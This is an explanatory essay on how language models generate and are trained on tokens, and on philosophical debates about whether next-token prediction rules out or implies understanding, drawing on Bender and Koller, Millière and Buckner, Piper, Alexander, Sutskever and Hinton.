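# Does "It Just Generates Tokens" Understate or Overstate the Intelligence of Language Models?

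## What it means to say a model just generates tokens

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and so do agents, which are programs that write software or work through other long tasks on a computer. The models handle text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. They produce their answers one token at a time, so people often say that a language model "just generates tokens" or "just predicts the next token".

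People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that language models generate tokens. Tyler Austin Harper, a writer at The Atlantic, argued in June 2025 that language models write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses", and that they are not smart in any recognisably human sense. Kelsey Piper quotes the passage to attack it in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) starts from the same mechanism but concludes that a system that is very good at predicting the next token "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

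### How a model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that can predict the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model works on tokens, so software first splits the text into them. In Williamson's example, the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" becomes ten tokens, including three for "echidna" ("ech", "id", "na"). Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257, and some current models have more than 200,000, according to Pietsch's *Words as Difference Makers* (2026).

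Each token enters the model as a list of numbers. The model is a neural network, made up of many layers of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer produces one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Given the unfinished sentence "The kettle is on the", a model might assign "stove" a probability of 0.50, "hob" 0.20, "table" 0.15, "boil" 0.10 and "fire" 0.05, with almost nothing for every other token. The network's work on this step ends with these probabilities, and a separate, much simpler routine then picks one token. The routine could always pick the most probable token, but Jurafsky and Martin explain that this produces generic and repetitive text. It could instead draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "stove" comes up half the time.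 With random draws, though, each odd token is rare, but there are so many of them that one comes up often enough to spoil the sentence.

The usual compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. In the textbook's example with a vocabulary of four words, the most likely word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1. Its probability rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, but falls to 0.27 at 10, where the probabilities are nearly uniform. The same model can therefore sound dull or erratic depending on a setting outside the network.

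If the draw gives "stove", the routine appends it and runs the whole calculation again on "The kettle is on the stove". This time a full stop might get a probability of 0.90. The loop continues until the draw produces a special token that marks the end of the response. Whatever the model has already written becomes part of its input and is processed in the same way as what the user typed.

Training also uses these probabilities. The training program works through text that people have already written, so it can look up which token came next. It then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next token was "stove", at 0.50, the loss is 0.69. If the model had given "stove" 0.90, the loss would have been 0.11. If the next token was "boil", at 0.10, the loss is 2.30. After each batch of text, the program averages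 the losses and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the average smaller.

The loss uses a logarithm because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The model's probability for the two tokens "stove" and full stop together is 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. The two losses, 0.69 and 0.11, add up to 0.80, which is minus the logarithm of 0.45. So lowering the average loss is the same as making whole passages of existing text more probable under the model. The average loss cannot reach zero because writers finish the same sentence in different ways. If they continued the kettle sentence in the proportions above, a perfect predictor would still average a loss of about 1.33 at that point.

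The formula also doesn't reflect why a token is hard to predict. Williamson illustrates this with two puzzles. In the first, a word is missing near the start of a 1909 algebra book, in a passage about a monkey, and a reader can only make reasonable guesses. In the second, a symbol is missing from the middle of a proof in Robin Hartshorne's *Algebraic Geometry*. A mathematician can tell from the paragraph that the symbol stands for a point, and someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. Both puzzles are next-token prediction, and the training program scores them the same way.

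This stage yields a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It replied with another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a sensible continuation of the text. To make the model useful, companies post-train it, further adjusting the same weights using example answers, human preferences and rewards for correct work. To build an agent, they add a harness, which is ordinary software that feeds the model text, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness.

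### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a model just generates tokens may mean any of these:

- Its output is only tokens.
- Its makers trained it only to predict tokens.
- Inside it there is only association between words.
- Therefore it cannot reason, plan or do serious harm.

A language model's output is only tokens by definition. Jurafsky and Martin, who are not sceptical about what models can do, write that in answering a question a model is "just predicting tokens". They extend this to agents, where the available actions are added to the set of tokens the model can generate. We learn very little from this description, just as knowing that a person at a keyboard produces only keystrokes doesn't help us predict whether they will write a shopping list or a proof.

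The claim about training is a matter of fact, and it holds only for base models. Teaching a model to follow instructions still means training it to predict tokens, now those of good answers, but later stages reward or discourage whole responses. Some readers of Piper's article objected that this merely shifts the probabilities of a machine that still predicts tokens. They are right that the loop does not change, but the meaning of "predict" does. In a base model, 0.50 for "stove" is an estimate of how often writers continue that way. After training on rewards, the number also depends on which responses scored well, and there is no existing body of text whose next token it estimates. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate account of the mechanism but rejects it as a complete account of the system, which seems right.

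Whether a model contains only associations is also a question of fact, but it is much harder to answer, and the training history does not settle it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) makes this point in its title. "Next-token predictor" describes the task the model was trained on and leaves open what that training produced inside the model.

In its crudest form, "association" would mean a table recording which words have followed which. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, imitated such a table by hand in 1948. He opened a book at random, read on until he met the word he had just written down, and copied the word after it. Williamson notes that this cannot work for longer phrases, even with the whole internet to search, because some short, sensible phrases have never appeared there. Google found no instance of "tickled an echidna"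 when the lecture notes were written up. A model that continues that phrase sensibly cannot be looking up what followed it before.

A subtler version of the claim that models do "only association" survives that argument. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, borrow a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Some steps in a computation depend on the particular content, as when a model has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Other steps run the same way whatever the content is, such as inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A". The claim then means that a model has only steps of the first kind, which researchers can test by looking for steps of the second. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the sceptical position that models match statistical patterns without any grasp of the facts behind them,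 and argues that the internal structures researchers have found count against it.

The last item on the list is an inference, as its "therefore" shows, and it needs a further premise to connect generating tokens with having limits. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, supplies one. Fortune (2026) reported his view that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence, because acting in the world depends on predicting the consequences of one's actions. He may be right, but his argument depends on the premise about what text can teach, and hardly at all on the output being tokens.

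*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) treats a model as a rule that assigns probabilities to the next state given the current one, and argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit such a computation. Whether a model reasons depends largely on the definition. Millière and Buckner discuss a demanding account, due to Paul Boghossian, on which a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion. A system could fail that condition and still produce a valid proof. The claim that a model "cannot do serious harm" is a forecast about events, so a dispute over the definition of reasoning cannot support it.

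Williamson's conclusion is also an inference, but in the opposite direction, and "some sort of understanding" could mean many different things. The Hartshorne puzzle shows that some tokens are nearly impossible to predict without knowing geometry. It does not show that a model with a low average loss predicted that token correctly, or that it did so the way a geometer would.

### What people mean by intelligence

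The word "intelligence" is at least as ambiguous as the phrase "just generates tokens". Rapaport (2026) observes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Alan Turing asked in his 1950 paper whether machines can think but put "intelligence" in its title, apparently treating the two as near synonyms. Rapaport likewise uses one term, a capitalised "Intelligent", to cover thinking, understanding and related abilities. That term is too broad for judging language models, because a model can do well on one measure of intelligence and badly on another. Four measures come up often.

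Competence is the ability to do a kind of task reliably, including in unfamiliar versions. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) have something close to this in mind in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature that concludes that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted by the philosophy site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). A test score can misrepresent competence. Millière and Buckner stress that a model may pass a test because the questions were in its training data, or because a superficial cue happened to match the right answers. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

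Other people care mostly about generalisation to new cases. François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills, a definition quoted in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026). Under this definition, a system that had practised every task would get no credit for the practice itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark in this tradition, puts a system into small game-like environments it has not seen before and counts the actions it takes to solve them. An AI system beats the benchmark when it needs no more actions than people do, averaged over all the private environments.

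A simpler test of generalisation is to alter a familiar problem slightly. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis, which adds that five of them were a bit smaller than average. This doesn't change the answer, since small kiwis still count. Yet in 2025 researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems. Those models are no longer current, but the example still shows why solving one problem is weaker evidence that a model can solve similar ones than it would be for a person.

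The choice between these two yardsticks can affect the conclusion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. Definitions based on skill acquisition risk being too narrow, measuring only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. Lin says current models have a substantial amount of functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the human kind. Much of the debate over whether models "really" understand is between people who would agree with both claims.

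Agency means having goals or intentions of one's own, and it comes in weaker and stronger forms. Millière and Buckner report Patrick Butlin's proposal that an agent is a system able to learn which outputs help to achieve a goal over several steps. Desires require more, including a coherent set of learned goals. Leonard Dung treats agency as having several dimensions, so a system may be strongly directed at a goal but have little autonomy. Agency is easy to confuse with competence because Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, combines the two. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* examines that definition along with Chollet's and three others, and argues that prediction alone satisfies none of them. Even if that is right, it would apply to a trained model only if prediction were all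 that went on inside it, which is disputed.

### When a description understates or overstates

Piper recommends judging a description of a model by how well it predicts what the model will do. We can turn this advice into a test in which a description understates a model's intelligence if someone who believed it would expect the model to do less than it does, and overstates it if they would expect more.

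Piper's own experiments apply this test to two models. Asked "who was the president in 1880", the base version of GPT-2 continued with a muddled clause about a president who resigned under fire and was elected to Congress in 1887. Someone who believed that the model only continues text would have expected something like this. Piper had also asked Claude for a base model that would run on a modest computer, and had GPT-2 working on a laptop within five minutes. The same person would not have expected that. So the description fits GPT-2 tolerably well but badly understates Claude. Part of the gap comes from size and age, since GPT-2 is a small model by current standards, as Piper notes.

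The same starting point can also lead people to overestimate a model. Someone who reasons that a model able to complete a proof in algebraic geometry must understand mathematics will expect it to solve a word problem that includes an irrelevant detail about a few undersized kiwis. That was too much to expect of the models of 2025. Piper suggests assuming instead that Claude will do what a very smart and very motivated person would do, but that assumption can fail on the same problems.

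Whether "it just generates tokens" understates or overstates a model's intelligence depends on what the believer means by it. If it means only that the output consists of tokens, it rules nothing out and creates no expectation about what the model can do. The answer also depends on which system is being discussed, because a base model, a chatbot and an agent with a harness can share most of their weights and do very different things. Lin asks anyone who makes a claim about capability or risk to specify the software around the model, its tools and the method of picking tokens.

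The test measures conduct, so it cannot show whether a model understands as a person does or whether it is conscious. Turing similarly replaced "can machines think?" with a question about how well a machine could play a part in a conversation, as Rapaport recounts. Judging a model by its conduct is a good way to assess risk, provided that its failures are included. Lin argues that people who regard models as mere parrots underestimate the dangers of unreliability, scale and misuse.

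## The argument that word patterns carry no meaning

People who call language models parrots are borrowing from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues. The reasoning behind the name appeared a year earlier in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), where Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. If they are right, we can know without looking inside a model that it holds only associations between words.

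Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contains only form, which is to say the marks, sounds or bytes in which language appears.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.

It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning. This is a better argument than what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which infers that because a model was trained to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. Bender and Koller argue that no learner can extract information that its data do not contain.

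Their first premise is that meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker may use e to communicate. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i, and a dictionary only helps with part of that. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer wants them to put a hand inside their coat.

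In the second premise, Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text, such as a base model. They allow that a system could learn some meaning if it also had photographs connected to the text, or sentences that people had labelled with the relations between them.

### The octopus

The argument depends most on its third premise, which Bender and Koller support with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is so good at spotting statistical patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

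O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and cannot build anything, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the reply's meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and O can't give her a useful answer.

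Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem. One continuation included advice for A to "punch the bear, and then run faster to the store", and another began with "#YouCanDoIt". They also had it continue "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They were wrong to argue that such sums were beyond any model trained purely on text, since later base models add small numbers easily. Millière and Buckner cite solving mathematical problems as an ability that can develop from text prediction alone.

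The bear example tests more than a grasp of meaning. Bender and Koller acknowledge that A needs her correspondent to reason and think creatively, as well as to know what "stick" refers to. GPT-2 was weak at all three.

### The parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) adopted this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and asked what happens when companies build ever larger models. "Stochastic" means involving chance. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". They argue that the output seems coherent because readers automatically imagine an author who meant something by it.

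Most of the paper is about data and social harm. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. The makers of another large dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues point out that this also suppresses sites built by and for LGBTQ people. They expect models to reproduce and amplify the prejudices in the remaining text. They want developers to collect only as much text as they can document. They also discuss environmental impact, citing an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

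"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. It also warns that extremists could fill a message board with generated posts, so that a recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. In such cases, nobody is accountable for the truth of the text.

Few of these harms would go away if the model understood what it produced. An extremist recruiter would welcome a system that understood its audience, and prejudice learned from Reddit would do just as much damage. The phrase "stochastic parrot" began as a warning, so it is odd to use it as a reason not to worry.

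Bender has not softened her position since. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender accepts that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex, but writes that they too are "only manipulating linguistic form". Others see reasoning in models' test results, but she suggests an alternative explanation, that the system models which words tend to follow which and the testers interpret its output as reasoning.

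Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered the parrot charge in 2022 by tweeting "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender regards this as an attempt to defuse the criticism. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she lists the brain-as-computer metaphor among the ways AI research dehumanises people.

The 2026 position goes further than the 2020 argument, in which Bender and Koller left room for systems that learn from something besides form. Companies post-train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and many chatbots also learn from images. To apply Bender and Koller's conclusion to Claude or ChatGPT, one would have to show that none of this extra training connects form to meaning, and the fact that the output is text does not show that.

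Bender went further in a talk at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers. Taken literally, this claim about competence is false. Millière and Buckner cite models that solve competition problems in mathematics with valid step-by-step proofs, and a random process would hardly ever get through a page of such steps. She may have meant that nothing in the system aims at truth, so right and wrong answers come out of the same process. That is a good reason to check the answers, but a process can be reliable without aiming at anything. Tree rings, for example, record a tree's age quite well.

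### What the text contains

People wrote the training text while dealing with ropes, coconuts and bears. Bender and Koller do not deny this, and they say that whatever O learned reflects what A and B meant. The dispute is over how much of that meaning a learner can recover from word patterns.

Bender and Koller's clearest case against recovering meaning from word patterns involves the programming language Java. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without any examples of what the programs do when they run. The model is then asked for a program's output. Bender and Koller agree that this test is ridiculous, and say that this is their point, because the training data leave out what the model would need.

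Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner might pick up the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

This reply looks weak. Suppose a unit test requires a function to return 8 when given 3 and 5. Training on next-token prediction penalizes a model at "8" unless it expected that number. Over millions of tests, one good way to keep the penalty low is to work out what functions return, and the tests don't need to be labeled as tests. Training may not find that solution, but the tests contain the information needed to find it.

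Ordinary prose contains similar records, such as lab reports, repair manuals and arguments about why a cake didn't rise. They are patchy, because people seldom write down what everyone can see. For example, Bender and Koller point out that four-legged dogs are far more common than the phrase "four-legged dog" would suggest. So the third premise is too strong. Text contains a great deal of information about the world, but its coverage is uneven, and we should expect a text-only learner to be uneven too.

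Bender and Koller also cite studies of how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they heard a live speaker but not when they heard a recording. But a base model is a very different learner and is exposed to orders of magnitude more words than any child, so we can't infer from these findings what it can extract from those words.

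Some philosophers think that a model's words refer to things in the world even if the model has learned nothing about those things. Millière and Buckner trace this idea to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a name refers through a chain of uses leading back to an original act of naming. That is why someone can talk about a historical figure while being wrong about nearly everything the person did. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that models could inherit reference in the same way, provided that they count as members of the linguistic community. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some defenders of inherited reference reply that a model's design, which makes it continue existing usage, can replace that intention. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and argues that mechanical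 repetition is enough.

If mechanical repetition is enough for words to refer to things, though, a photocopier's output also refers to coconuts. Inherited reference may well be real, but it adds nothing to what a system can do.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill offer an account more relevant to ability, in which a concept's meaning lies in its connections to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists, and text is full of evidence about how the idea relates to energy, friction and fraud. On this view, a model can learn meanings from text because people display these connections in what they write. The philosopher Ned Block, an early defender of the general approach, held that the network of concepts must also link perception with action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. Critics also doubt that statistical correlations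 amount to the inferential connections the theory needs.

### Learning from judgements of accuracy

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière approach the problem through the model's internal states, in an argument that Millière and Buckner summarise. To represent something, a state must do more than correlate with it. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do too. If the state stood for whatever triggers it, it would stand for "fly or bee", and the frog could never mistake a bee for a fly. To explain how such mistakes are possible, many philosophers say the state has the function of detecting flies, because evolution preserved it for helping frogs catch them.

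Training is also a process of selection. Next-token prediction preserves internal states that help predict text, so their function seems to concern text. Mollo and Millière argue that post-training changes this. When people reward answers for being accurate, training preserves states because they help produce accurate answers, so those states can acquire the function of tracking facts about the world. On this account, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to acquire that function.

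Schüle (2024) disagrees about what post-training does. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, he argues that it mainly controls the output and leaves the internal representations much as they were, and he points out that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities before any such training. He may be right without refuting Mollo and Millière, since an old structure can acquire a new function. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly. But his point suggests that the abilities came first, and that the new function changes how philosophers should describe them more than it changes what the model can do.

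A version of the frog's problem also arises here. Human judges approve of true answers, but also of false ones that convince them. If training selects only for their approval, the function might be to track answers that are "true or convincing" rather than only true ones. The argument is stronger when the judges can check the facts.

### Bodies and intentions

Bender and Koller do not think a system needs a body to understand language. In one test they imagine, a system must say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping, and they would accept correct answers as something a system that understands English can produce.

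Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher, has cited the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender objects in her 2026 lecture that the comparison likens disabled people to something that is not human. Keller's case shows that a person can form concepts without sight and hearing, but it leaves open whether anything can form them from text alone, because Keller could touch things and had a teacher.

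Intention is harder to set aside, because Bender and Koller build it into their definition of meaning. But they define understanding as recovering what the speaker wanted to communicate, which a system might do without wanting to communicate anything itself. Bender and colleagues argue separately that a model has no communicative intent of its own. If so, the model does not mean what it writes the way a person would, but it might still interpret a request correctly.

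In an example Bender discusses, the police denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" most likely means the protesters instead of the police, which affects the pronoun in a French translation. Bender says that choosing correctly in general takes social knowledge and an understanding of the text, although surface patterns can approximate this. Anyone who accepts that has to decide how reliably a system must interpret such pronouns correctly in unfamiliar sentences before understanding becomes a better explanation than approximation. A system could meet any such standard without wanting to communicate anything.

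### The machine that looks everything up

A sceptic can accept that models answer well and still deny that they have any underlying ability, since the models may have memorised so much that they can always find a reply. Bender and Koller say that the octopus in their thought experiment could keep passing as a human correspondent without learning meaning only if it memorised infinitely many pairs of messages and responses.

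In 1981 Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges for a suitable reply. Block meant it as a counterexample to Turing's test, since it would converse as well as a person while plainly not thinking.

No real model is a Blockhead, because models can continue phrases, such as "tickled an echidna", that an internet search did not find. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, adds that copying avoids the need for reasoning only if the question and answer already appear together in the training data as one sequence. The world doesn't contain enough text for that to happen in general. If the model retrieves a passage from elsewhere, it has to select one that answers the question, which is itself a difficult inference.

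Models do memorise some of their training data, however. Millière and Buckner cite studies from 2025 which found that models reproduce some training passages word for word but also produce text found nowhere in their training data, and that they can memorise only a limited amount. Bender and colleagues reported in 2021 that larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones to attempts to extract personal information from their training data.

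New wording also proves little, because a program that swaps the names in a stored letter produces a letter nobody has written before. A more serious version of the charge is that models blend memorised examples and fail on problems too different from all of them. To test this, researchers have to control what the model saw in training. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, a pattern they could not have copied from any training example.

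Networks did worse on other controlled tests. Yao and Koller (2022), also discussed by Millière and Buckner, tested how the standard type of network interprets artificial sentences. Related tests had shown that such networks were nearly perfect when a familiar word appeared in a new place within a familiar structure. They failed almost completely when the structure was new, for instance when phrases such as "on the table in the room" were nested more deeply than in training. Later researchers traced part of the failure to quirks in the format of the benchmark's answers, and the networks improved significantly without them. The results rule out pure lookup, but they don't support the assumption that a model that handles one case has learned the general rule.

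### Meaning and competence

Bender and Koller expected O's use of language to eventually diverge from that of someone who understands it. Their argument supports this prediction only if we also assume that the tasks in question require meaning, and their own discussion of translation casts doubt on that assumption. By 2018 researchers had built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

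If translation does not require understanding, perhaps proofs and computer programs don't either. In that case, no success by a model can refute the argument about meaning, but we can no longer use the argument to predict which tasks the model will fail. Anyone who wants to use it that way has to accept the model's successes as evidence against it.

If the argument is right about models trained only on text, such a model could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. It also would not mean what it wrote, so a confident sentence would not show that anyone had checked the facts or would take responsibility for them. These are real limits, and the second matters to anyone who takes advice from a chatbot.

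But O's advice could still be good. Suppose O had listened to thousands of conversations about camping and hunting, and answered A's plea with workable instructions for making a spear. A could follow them to make one, even though she would be doing all the interpreting, as Bender and Koller say.

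## What the training objective does and does not show

Bender and Koller based their argument on what the training text leaves out. A simpler argument, more common in magazines, is that a base model is trained only to estimate the next token, so that must be all it can do. Others conclude from the same fact that a model that predicts text well enough must understand it.

### From the task to a limit

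Harper's Atlantic article draws the sceptical conclusion in strong terms. Language models, he wrote, "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". The word "cannot" covers every model of this kind, including future ones, so no list of present failures could support it. It needs an argument like this:

1. The makers of a language model trained it to predict the next token.
2. A system can do only what its makers trained it to do.
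3. Understanding and reasoning are something other than predicting the next token.
4. So a language model cannot understand or reason.

Harper doesn't set out his case in steps, but his account of how models write is relevant to what they "cannot" do only if something like the second and third premises is true. According to Piper in The Argument, he has also promoted the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. To rebut that claim, his conclusion would have to cover competence at paid work as well as understanding.

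Piper calls such claims "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath coined for statements about climate change that are rarely literally false but still mislead. Her first reply is about training. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter" to her question about 1880, the base version of GPT-2 continued with the correspondence of a Mrs. Taylor instead of answering. A model with further training tries to answer in verse, although hardly anyone has ever written that question and received such an answer.

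She also points out that a chatbot can write grammatical English that is deliberately surprising, which it should fail to do if it could only produce the most likely next word. A defender of the argument can reply that surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for surprising text. But in that sense, a valid proof is also the likely continuation of a request for a proof, so the third premise no longer distinguishes prediction from reasoning.

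Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in the inference they call the redescription fallacy. It ignores post-training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake is more serious. Piper credits almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour to work done after the base model exists, but one of her readers replied that almost all the information is already in the base model. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar point in March 2023, saying that post-training shapes how the network behaves rather than adding new knowledge (Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). Training on rewards has since made that distinction less clear. Still, if much of the ability does come from the base model, pointing to post-training won't answer the sceptic. The better answer is that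 even a model trained only on prediction may develop other abilities, such as translation.

### Evolution, prediction and thought

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the sceptics are confusing levels of optimisation. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction. A genome is too small to store a native language or a mother's face, so it builds a brain that can learn them. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. Both processes helped produce a person's ability to add up a column of figures by carrying the one, but the calculation itself does not involve having children or predicting sensations.

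Alexander compares AI companies to evolution, next-token prediction to the brain's predictions about its senses, and the trained network's computation to thought. Researchers who have looked inside such a network found something much stranger than a table of which tokens follow which. One of Alexander's examples is a monk who swears an oath of celibacy, using a brain that natural selection shaped for reproduction.

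The comparison between predictive coding and training is loose. Alexander calls it "not exact" and says the popular comparison with evolution is "slightly off" because it matches evolution with the wrong level. Predictive coding may also explain less of the brain than he assumes. Unlike a child, who can push a cup off a table to see what happens, a base model receives text that other people chose and wrote.

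To refute the second premise, though, we need only one process that selected for one thing and produced an ability to do another. Evolution is such a process, no matter how little brains resemble language models. Alexander goes further when he writes that what training has built inside an AI looks like "good, normal thinking". Evolution would support that claim only if brains and language models were closely alike. A selection criterion guarantees very little by itself, since natural selection also shaped jellyfish for reproduction without giving them the ability to do algebra.

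Lin treats "just autocomplete" as a folk theory, an informal explanation people use to decide how to act. People who use the slogan are right about the mechanism but confuse the training objective with the system people eventually use, and Lin finds traces of this mistake in official rules. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". The warning is true, but Lin objects that it contrasts the two kinds of plausibility when the result depends on the prompts, tools and checks around the model.

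Sceptics can answer Lin by agreeing that a predictor connected to a database does more than a predictor alone, but crediting the database for the difference. Millière and Buckner's objection is harder to answer because it applies to the network by itself.

The training objective still matters. Millière and Buckner accept that the objective and the data plausibly constrain what a model can learn. They add that researchers can use complexity theory to prove limits on transformers, the networks behind most current language models, unless engineers change the design or how the networks are run. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) traces some failures to which tokens a model is trained to predict. One is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot work out that B is A.

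A sceptic who identifies a limit of this kind and shows where it comes from has a real argument, but saying "it only predicts tokens" does not identify one. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) explains why. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so for any way of writing, however carefully planned, there is some next-token predictor that would write in exactly that way. This does not show that training will find that predictor.

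### From good prediction to understanding

Sutskever's best-known example comes from the same 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, held the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. He asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal, and the network must predict the next word. Sutskever argued that a network which gets better at predicting such words understands more of the text. He called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network which compresses it well has to learn about the people and events that produced it. He also said that a model trained only on text knows that red is more similar to orange than to blue, although it has never seen a colour.

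Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the same case more bluntly. He says that to be really good at predicting the next word, you have to understand what people are saying: "That's the only way." The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes and disputes this in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023). Hinton has kept this view. R&D World reported that he told the Ai4 conference that people understand language in much the same way as large language models do. He also recalled building a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean.

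Gelman doubts Hinton's claim that understanding is "the only way" to be good at autocomplete. He says he does a lot of glorified autocomplete himself in research meetings. Someone describes a problem, it reminds him of another, and he says so, which often helps the others even though his own grasp of the problem is shallow. At other times he has to stop and think hard, which feels different. One commenter on his post reversed Hinton's argument, reasoning that if ChatGPT is good at autocomplete and does not understand, then understanding is not the only way. As the commenter admits, that premise is about as weak as Hinton's.

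Gelman's evidence is not very strong either. A feeling of effort is a poor guide to the mechanism behind it, and another commenter pointed out that his free association draws on years of logical reasoning. Someone without that background who free-associated in a meeting would probably be less helpful. But the commenter who reversed Hinton's argument also asked how Hinton knows that there is no other way, and Hinton gives no reason in the passage Gelman quotes.

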